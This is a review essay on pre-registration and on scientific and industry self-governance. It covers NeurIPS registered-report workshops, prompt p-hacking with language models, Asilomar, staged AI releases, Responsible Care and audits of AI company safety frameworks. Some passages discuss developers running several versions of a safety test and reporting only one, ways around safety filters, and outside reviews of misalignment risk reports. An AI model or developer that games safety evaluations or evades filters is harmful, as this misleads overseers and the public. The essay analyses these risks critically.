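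Registered reports should make the most difference, since they address both p-hacking and publication bias. Vaccaro cites several comparisons in which registered studies had smaller effects and more null results than others, including one by Anne Scheel and colleagues on registered reports in psychology. For a rough idea of how often studies would have positive results without these two problems, suppose that half of all tested hypotheses are true, and that studies detect 80% of true effects and have a 5% false positive rate. Then 42.5% of studies would have positive results, 40% from true hypotheses and 2.5% from false ones. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share would only be 80%.

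### Who chooses to register

In all of these comparisons, researchers chose whether to register, and those who did may already have been more careful. The difference in results may therefore come from their habits rather than from registration. As evidence of this, Wacker and colleagues found that 62% of the registered brain studies reported a calculation of statistical power (how likely the study was to detect a real effect), compared with 14% of the others. The groups did not differ in sample size, however, so larger samples can't explain the difference in results.

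The registered and unregistered studies may also differ in subject matter. All three studies that repeated earlier work were registered, and repeating a doubtful finding is more likely to produce a null result. On the other hand, 15 of the 26 teams already had at least some of their data when they registered. If some had also looked at the data, registration had less chance to prevent p-hacking, and the comparison would underestimate the effect of proper registration.

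Brodeur and colleagues reduce the problem by looking only at randomised trials, which are more alike than studies in general. But economists still choose whether to write a detailed plan, and those who do may differ from those who don't. To settle the matter, a funder or journal would have to require detailed plans from a random half of its researchers. It should then have other teams repeat the findings, because a fall in positive results means findings are more reliable only if the missing ones were false. Positive results could also fall because studies were too small to detect real effects.

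On balance, a detailed plan probably makes findings somewhat more reliable, and a vague registration probably does very little.

### Two workshops at NeurIPS

AI researchers have tried pre-registration on a small scale, first in a trial at a computer vision conference in 2019 and then in workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. The organisers complained in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* that the field rewards authors for beating the best existing score on a benchmark (a standard public test), so authors leave out negative results and other groups waste time getting the same results again. For the second workshop, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues reported in *The pre-registration workshop* that they had already had several requests to repeat the event.

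Authors submitted a proposal without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the design of the experiments. Authors whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments and submitted a full paper. In 2021, reviewers in the second round mainly checked whether the authors had made a good-faith attempt to do what they had proposed. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that most people would call this a registered report. Ordinary pre-registration is easier to organise because it needs no reviewers, only someone to time-stamp a document.

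| Workshop | Accepted proposals | Completed papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | At least 24 | 23 |
| 2021 | 10 | 3 |

PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 completed papers. At least one more team had an accepted proposal. According to the summary of its workshop talk, *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (2020), the results would appear in the same volume, but they are not there. Because the volume lists only finished work, the completion rate for that year is unclear.

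The 2021 figures are clearer. The workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, while dblp's index, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), lists three completed papers. Authors had a little over six months between acceptance and the deadline. Researchers could still ask the other seven teams why their papers are missing. They may have run out of time, published elsewhere or lost interest when the results disappointed them. If they were disappointed, publication bias had returned through the authors rather than the reviewers.

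Ten proposals is also very few for a year when the main conference received more than 9,000 submissions. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) saw no sign that the workshops had changed what researchers do. The organisers don't compare the completed papers with ordinary ones on any of their pages, so the workshops are evidence that AI researchers can do registered reports, but hardly any evidence on whether the findings are more reliable.

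### Reusable test data and a template for prediction

Machine learning has its own protection against self-deception. Researchers split their data into three parts. They train candidate models on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between them, and test the chosen model on the third (the test set). They are supposed to use the test set only once. If they adjust the model after seeing a bad test score and test again, they are using the test data to choose a model, and the new score will tend to be too high.

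Even researchers who use the test set correctly can choose a question that makes their results look better. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study on predicting how often people share a post on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was close to 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first and present it as a success.

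They therefore propose a registration in two phases:

1. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome they want to predict, the data and how they will prepare it, the measure of success, and the simpler methods they will use for comparison.
2. After training but before the test, they record the finished model, any changes to the first form, and whether they have already had access to the test data.

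Researchers can still experiment freely while they train the model, which is when most experimenting in machine learning happens. They only have to decide beforehand what counts as success.

Six doctoral students tried the template in 90-minute sessions. They had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Filling in the first form made several students settle questions they would otherwise have left open, such as how to replace missing answers. One student decided during training that another method of replacing them would have been better, but kept to the plan. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure.

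Three of the students told interviewers that after a disappointing test score they would take steps that involved going back to the test data, even though they had just filled in a form meant to discourage this. Hofman and colleagues suggest that some researchers need more training than a 90-minute session allows, which is plausible. But the answers also suggest that the template by itself may not change what people do, even if it makes a second look at the test data easier to detect. The study shows how people use the form, but with six volunteers and no control group, it can't establish whether their models would have been more reliable.

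A bigger difficulty is that the test data are often public. In a clinical trial, the obvious deadline for registering is when the first patient gets the treatment. Language researchers often use datasets that have been online for years, so they may already have worked with the test set on another project or read papers that describe what works on it.

Søgaard and colleagues present the argument as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One observes that requiring registration before data collection would allow only one registered study per dataset. Since few papers in language processing introduce a new dataset, the rule would do nothing for most of the field. The other replies that it is a bad habit for a whole field to tune its methods to the same few benchmarks, and that a rule that led people to make new test sets would be welcome. Both are right, but new test sets cost money,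 and the rule provides no funding for them.

The dialogue also includes a researcher who expects one method to beat its rivals, finds on three datasets that it doesn't, and keeps looking for datasets until it does on three others. Naming the datasets in a plan beforehand would expose this. Pre-registration would be less useful for the many AI papers that explore how a model behaves without testing a hypothesis. Both philosophers accept that such work needs no registration, but the sceptic worries that supervisors would steer students away from it if registered studies were more likely to be accepted.

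### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Language models make it easier to pre-register an analysis after seeing its results. Researchers in many fields now use them to label data, for example to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment. If the first wording of the prompt shows no effect, the researcher can try others within minutes, register one that does, and run it again as if for the first time. Readers can't detect this from the time stamp, which only shows when the plan was filed.

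Thomas and colleagues propose a way around this:

1. The researcher settles on the prompts, settings and analysis with the help of existing models.
2. The researcher registers all of this, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits until a company releases the first eligible model.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

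Nobody can tune a prompt to a model that hasn't been released. The method therefore depends on whether a prompt that gives a false result on one model also gives one on the next.

Thomas and colleagues set up two tasks with known answers, so that any effect found would be false. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not. The team assumed that none were, because the reviews predate widely available language models. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day on which the person had eaten fewer calories. There had been no treatment, so the second day should be picked about half the time.

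They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some changed the wording, for instance by hinting that polished language suggests AI, and others changed the randomness of the output or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The main measure was:

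mitigation rate = hacks that fail on the next model ÷ all hacks for which there is a next model

If a model gave no valid output under a configuration, the one after it counted as the next model.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Hacks as a share of all valid results | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

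Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice and registered the experiment in March 2026. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20. That is a good result, but with only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

The thresholds are fixed percentages rather than significance tests, partly because an ordinary test doesn't work when the true value is exactly zero. A test would work for the food diaries, and on 100 pairs it would require about 59%. Only two of the 44 hacks reached that level, and neither did so on the next model. Random guessing would pass the 53% threshold about 31% of the time.

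The last row of the table indicates that most hacks for the food diaries were probably lucky fluctuations, which disappear on any fresh model. For these diaries, 24% of all valid results counted as hacks, and 27% of hacks recurred on the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. For the peer reviews, 26% of hacks recurred, while 12% of results overall were hacks, so some of those configurations did push models towards the false answer.

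Many p-hackers rely on lucky fluctuations, so a method that removes them is still useful. But the experiment provides less evidence about prompts deliberately written to get the same false answer from every model. Thomas and colleagues did test two strategies for picking the most promising configuration, and at least 60% of the hacks still failed. Within each company's models, the failure rate stayed at or above 50%, though there were few cases per company.

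Thomas and colleagues also checked whether real effects survive, because a method that blocked every result would have a perfect mitigation rate. They resampled the food diaries to create true differences of known size. Rerunning the analysis with the next model reproduced these differences about as often as rerunning it with the original model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short compared with most research delays.

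Researchers who use a newer model still need to commit in advance by registering, because four of the six later models could also be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. Even then, a researcher can pick a convenient dataset beforehand, since only the model has to be new.

### The dispute over experiments on AI agents

Some experiments use language models as participants. Researchers have the models play economic games or answer moral dilemmas, either as a cheap substitute for people or to learn how AI agents will behave when they negotiate and buy things for someone. Vaccaro argued at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that researchers should routinely pre-register such experiments.

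Vaccaro ran a simulation to show what can go wrong, using anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. It covered 2,430 versions of the experiment, with different models, prompts, questions and ways of handling outliers. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could choose three models that showed the effect and report that it held "across three models".

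In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and the rule for handling refusals. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If a researcher tried 15 prompts and used one, readers should know about the other 14, even though the researcher may have done nothing wrong.

The economist John Horton and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that registration makes little sense here. They wrote that it works for traditional experiments because these are expensive to repeat, but when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register, because nothing else stops a researcher from trying versions until one works. Registration is now widely accepted for statistical analyses that combine published studies, which researchers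 can also repeat for almost nothing.

Vaccaro is right that low cost makes p-hacking easier, but it also makes it feasible to run and report every version. At Horton's prices, all 2,430 versions would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours to run one after another. Reporting them all would be more informative than registering a single version and reporting only that. Vaccaro allows for this by letting researchers register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results. Registration is still needed to fix the set, because authors can also be selective about which robustness checks they run, as Thomas and colleagues note.

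A related objection is that AI researchers already publish their code, so anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that this lets others reproduce the published version but doesn't reveal the versions the researchers abandoned. Reviewers could look for those, but few have the time. Registration is better in this respect because it gives the responsibility to the researchers, who know what they tried.

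The hardest objection for Vaccaro to answer is that researchers can explore first and register afterwards. The template relies on them to disclose earlier attempts and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Dishonest researchers can lie about both, and Vaccaro can only reply that a written record makes lying riskier. Thomas and colleagues have a better answer for research where any good model will do, which is to test a successor model. This doesn't work when the question is about one particular model, because a result for its successor would answer a different question.

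### How reliability could affect misuse

All these studies measure reliability, or signs of it such as the share of positive results. None measures misuse. Pre-registration can affect misuse only indirectly, mainly through safety evaluations, which companies and outside groups use to test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work.

Suppose a safety test wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the developer can run 11 independent versions of the test and report only one that the model passed, the chance of a wrong clearance rises to 43%, by the same formula as before. The versions could differ in much the same choices that researchers make in other experiments with language models, such as which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a harmful answer. A plan that fixed these choices before the test would bring the chance back to 5%.

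This would reduce misuse only if somebody acted on the result, for instance by delaying the release or adding a safeguard, and if people who wanted to misuse the model couldn't easily use another one. The test would also have to measure the right thing. Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers can register a measure that poorly predicts how a system performs in the real world. For example, a test made up of blunt requests for help with a crime might show very reliably that a model refuses them, but not whether it refuses the disguised requests that actual criminals make.

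More reliable research can also help attackers, who can use a well-planned study of how to get around a safety filter to learn which methods work. And if an evaluator publishes the exact questions in advance, the developer can train the model to pass them. The evaluator can avoid this by filing the plan privately, since existing registries let researchers time-stamp a plan and keep it confidential until they are ready to release it.

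## Case histories and audits of self-governance

Checklists, ethics reviews and registered plans apply to one paper or project at a time. Whole fields and industries have also tried to restrain themselves, and for some of these attempts there are records of what people stopped doing and how much harm followed.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee also called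 for an international meeting, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues organised at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*).

The pause lasted about seven months, and laboratories appear to have respected it. At Asilomar, almost everyone agreed that the work could resume if each experiment had precautions to match its estimated risk. These included physical precautions, such as sealed cabinets and restricted rooms, and biological ones, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants kept a few experiments off limits, including copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* in May 1975.

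The agreement had no penalties of its own. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines modeled on the meeting's rules, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. Researchers who broke the guidelines could lose their grants, but companies could choose whether to comply.

Asilomar is the clearest case of a scientific community changing what its members did as well as what they wrote. It is much less certain that it prevented any harm. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years because the experiments had turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. The seven-month delay was still reasonable, since nobody knew that at the time.

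The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of them depended on a few public funders. There were no products yet, so nobody lost a market by waiting, and everyone knew that the pause would lead to a meeting where they could argue for ending it.

Critics object mainly to what the organisers left out. The meeting dealt with laboratory accidents but not with biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes, and the public had almost no say. The journalist Eugene Russo describes those present as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". People who wanted to do the experiments had therefore defined the problem as one they could solve themselves with better equipment.

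This omission is serious for misuse, because containment depends on the people in the laboratory wanting to keep the organism inside. In the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and rules about sealed cabinets could not have stopped it. The meeting has nevertheless become a model for other fields. *Asilomar Case Summary* cites a 2010 news report on climate engineers who went to Asilomar because they also wanted to write their own rules.

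### The protein designers' commitments

Protein designers use AI to invent proteins that do not exist in nature, for example as drugs or vaccines. The same methods might help someone design a toxin. After a summit in October 2023, leading scientists in the field drew up community commitments. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, they promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse". The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* reports that more than 170 heads of research teams signed in 2024.

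Two of the promises are specific enough to check. Signatories must report research practices that concern them, and they may buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The reasoning for the second is that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which normally requires ordering the DNA. The Decoder quotes the signatories as calling DNA manufacture "a key biosecurity checkpoint". They generally favour open access to AI systems but accept that it may have to be restricted if a system poses unresolved risks. They also promised to review the commitments regularly.

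Unlike Asilomar, this agreement addresses misuse directly. It also passes part of the duty to DNA suppliers, who see every order and can refuse one, which the inventor of a design program can't do. But a supplier that screens orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences could miss a toxin that an AI has designed from scratch.

The larger difficulty is that the rule on suppliers applies only to people who have signed it, and somebody planning an attack would not sign. It can reduce misuse only indirectly, by taking enough business away from suppliers that don't screen to make them start screening or close. 170 laboratories may be too few to do that. A law or a funder's rule that covered every supplier would work more reliably, much as the NIH's funding conditions did after Asilomar.

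Some important developers were also missing at the start. GeekWire noted that the early signers did not include researchers at Google DeepMind, which made the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The company pointed to Google's own AI principles and to the consultation it had held before releasing AlphaFold. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* describes a follow-up meeting in January 2025 at which experts recommended actions for policy practitioners and funders as well as scientists. Including these groups is sensible because signatories cannot punish one another. The 1974 letter was less demanding than these commitments, but compliance was easier to check because the letter named the types of experiment to stop. Under the newer commitments, honest scientists can disagree about whether a project is "likely to cause overall harm".

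### Holding back a model

AI companies can also build a model and then limit who can use it. Three cases, one from 2019 and two from 2026, show how differently this can work.

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two Brown University students had already published their replica, which Shevlane and Dafoe discuss. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

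This doesn't show that the staged release of GPT-2 worked. The model's passages soon became incoherent, and propagandists may have found it less useful than cheap human writers. The students' replica also shortened the wait for a determined misuser from nine months to six. The delay did give outside researchers time to study how well people and programs could detect generated text, though there wasn't a large amount of it in circulation to practise on.

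In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

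The aim was to give defenders a head start. Two months can be enough to repair a well-maintained program, but many hospitals and small companies take far longer to install updates. In one respect the head start was longer than two months, because the public version had safeguards that attackers had to get around unless they found another model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap applied to Mythos, a downloadable equivalent would have been expected in October or November.

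At about that time the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, first as a service on 23 October and then as downloadable weights on 4 November. Moonshot cannot filter requests to copies on other people's computers, so it tried to limit what the model learned by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

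| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | The larger versions | General access | Training material on cyberattacks |
| For how long | About nine months | About two months, then a same-class model with safeguards | Permanently, in Moonshot's own version |
| What others could get meanwhile | A replica after six months | Downloadable models some months behind | Other models, including closed ones with safeguards |
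| Evidence on misuse | No strong evidence of any by November 2019 | Tests of ability, not counts of attacks | Tests of ability, and only a month of open weights |

Moonshot's method has the advantage of also affecting people who download the model and remove its refusals. But someone with the missing material can train the model on it afterwards, and an attacker who doesn't can still get plenty from a model that scores 81%. The 9.5 points matter only if they include the harder steps of a real attack, and a single percentage can't show whether they do.

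In each of these cases the company alone decided what to hold back and when to stop. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) had proposed that outside expert panels help set an acceptable level of risk, and that the requirements for publication rise with the danger. It also proposed a record of papers refused because of their risk, including the subfield and the authors' institutions. Such a record would capture some of the restraint that studies of published papers miss.

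### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The longest test of a voluntary industry code comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered over the following years. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt.

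*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes Responsible Care, a chemical industry program with ten principles and six codes. The codes contained over 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, safety and emergencies. They specified what kinds of activity companies had to carry out, but not what results to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could choose by how much, and in principle could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. A board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

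King and Lenox tested whether this reduced pollution. Since 1987 US law had required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, so there were figures for members and non-members from before the programme and after it. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The analysis had three steps:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
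2. They estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and subtracted this from what it did emit.
3. They averaged these differences for each firm, giving larger facilities more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after the programme began, but only among non-members, while members continued at their previous pace.

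None of the analyses found that joining Responsible Care made a firm cleaner, but it is less certain that members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it was unlikely to detect a difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Responsible Care may also have helped indirectly, if it led campaigners and regulators to put more pressure on non-members.

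King and Lenox favour an explanation that combines free riding with a form of responsibility shifting. Membership made good and bad firms look alike, which gave the bad ones a kind of insurance, because after an accident a firm could say it had followed accepted practice. An author can use a completed ethics checklist in the same way.

King and Lenox contrasted this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's self-regulating body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, they competed less, and a government regulator backed it. It twice showed the regulator its findings on a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that an industry code may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", meaning people outside the industry who can find out what its members do.

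#### What outside certification added

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recounts that the chemical industry, after some initial resistance, responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and setting up a system for disciplining firms that fell short. He thought these changes had helped. Members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, and the programme seemed to have raised the share prices of chemical firms.

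Certification by an outside auditor became compulsory for members in 2005, which allowed economists to test one half of the "informed outsiders" idea.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions of members | No benefit from membership, possibly slower improvement |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Emissions after compulsory certification | No discernible effect |
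| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Accidents after compulsory certification | No statistically significant effect |

Both later studies compared members with plants outside the programme, before and after the change, and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found the same result under several sets of assumptions. So did Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could more easily have missed a modest effect.

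A likely reason for the disappointing results is that auditors certified management systems rather than emissions. They could confirm that a company had a procedure for reducing waste and kept records of it, but the company could pass while emitting as much as before, which made this kind of audit little better than a form signed by the chief executive.

Accidents may be an exception to this discouraging record. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership itself, before certification, reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants a year under one statistical method and by 2.99 under another. These estimates differ too much for much confidence in the size of the effect, but its direction makes sense. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. The papers on penetration-testing agents showed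 a similar pattern, with many precautions for the laboratory and few against misuse by strangers. Misuse of AI also falls mostly on outsiders, which is a reason to expect voluntary codes to do less against misuse than against accidents.

### Audits of AI companies

Most audits of AI companies check whether the companies have published policies, because outsiders can see that for themselves. Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that a company follows it or that following it prevents harm.

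#### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and marking AI-generated pictures and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored each company on each indicator, for 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest through discussion. Many of the disagreements came from vague wording in the commitments.

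The average score across the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), and Apple, which had the least time, scored lowest (13%). All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority.

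Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, although a thief who copies the weights also escapes every safeguard on the company's servers. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible, because there were three indicators and none of the other five companies met all of them. Companies scored highest on marking generated content, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no models for pictures or sound and so passed automatically. The average among the other eight was 84%.

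A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some may have protected their model weights well but had good reasons not to disclose how. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection. The 53% therefore measures how far companies documented their compliance, which is only indirect evidence of compliance and even less direct evidence of safety.

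The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, well above those that followed, but they were mostly the largest developers and would probably have had more safety staff and published documents anyway. There are no scores from before 2023 for comparison. The study's recommendations would help, especially the one that companies report after six months what they did for each promise. According to the study, the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent already adopted some of its advice.

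#### The Seoul commitments and frontier safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a more demanding promise: each would publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework had to define what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below it. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

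METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy by March 2025, or 60% of the signatories. This is a fairly good record for a promise without penalties, but a company can keep the promise by publishing a framework whose thresholds are too vague for anyone to tell when a model has crossed one. Readers also can't tell from a framework what happens inside the company when a threshold would delay or prevent a release.

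Anthropic has published more than most companies about its self-governance, so outsiders can examine whether it follows its own rules. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The report is 186 pages long and includes sections on its own limitations and Claude's review of one risk assessment. It also lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A company that sets its own thresholds can change one shortly before reaching it, which a regulated company can't do, though a revision may well be right when the old threshold no longer fits.

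According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post with the same name as the report, the company disclosed that one of its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The gap concerned known types of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic raised its earlier assessment of that risk, though an attack would also require someone able and willing to exploit the gap. The company had a policy, and people there presumably believed they were following it. Eleven months is a long time to miss such a gap at a company with this much safety staff, and companies that look less hard may have similar gaps they don't know about. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse.

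#### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have examined these reports in increasing depth. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) of the February report, METR objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before automating it completely. It also doubted the survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR wrote one version of the review for the report as it stood in April and another that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Outside review can evidently do more while the text can still be changed than after publication.

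Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report's internal version, so they could find weak arguments but not facts that the company had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

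METR then had much deeper access for its assessment of automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more computing power. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic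 had told investors that it might cross it imminently. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Three months after the company's own report, an outside body with access to internal data reached a less reassuring conclusion, and within days the company declared the threshold met. The review may not have caused the declaration, since the models had also kept improving. But it is hard to imagine readers reaching the same conclusion from the August report alone.

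METR's access came with conditions, however. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be true, and publishing the evidence could have made things worse. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that they are taking METR's word for part of the argument.

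METR is clearly an informed outsider in King and Lenox's sense. It can embarrass a company but not punish one, and it needs an invitation to review one. The companies most in need of such a review have the least reason to invite it. The acceleration review also concerned the pace of AI research, not misuse, though a late warning about that pace can also leave less time to prepare safeguards against misuse.

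### When promises become law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, explain important changes to it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

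According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, California's law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they know most about their models. Public bodies check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have since also passed laws on frameworks, transparency and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

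Letting a company decide what its framework says, but legally requiring the company to follow it, creates an incentive to write vague commitments. A company that promises a specific safeguard can now break the law by failing to provide it, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to break. To avoid liability for a lapse such as an eleven-month gap in a filter, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less about filters. Researchers could check whether frameworks become vaguer by comparing versions from before and after 2026.

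The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on everyone who offers general-purpose models there, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. For the most powerful models, signatories agree to write a safety framework, report serious incidents, and assess specified risks, including help with weapons and cyberattacks. As adopted, the Act lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

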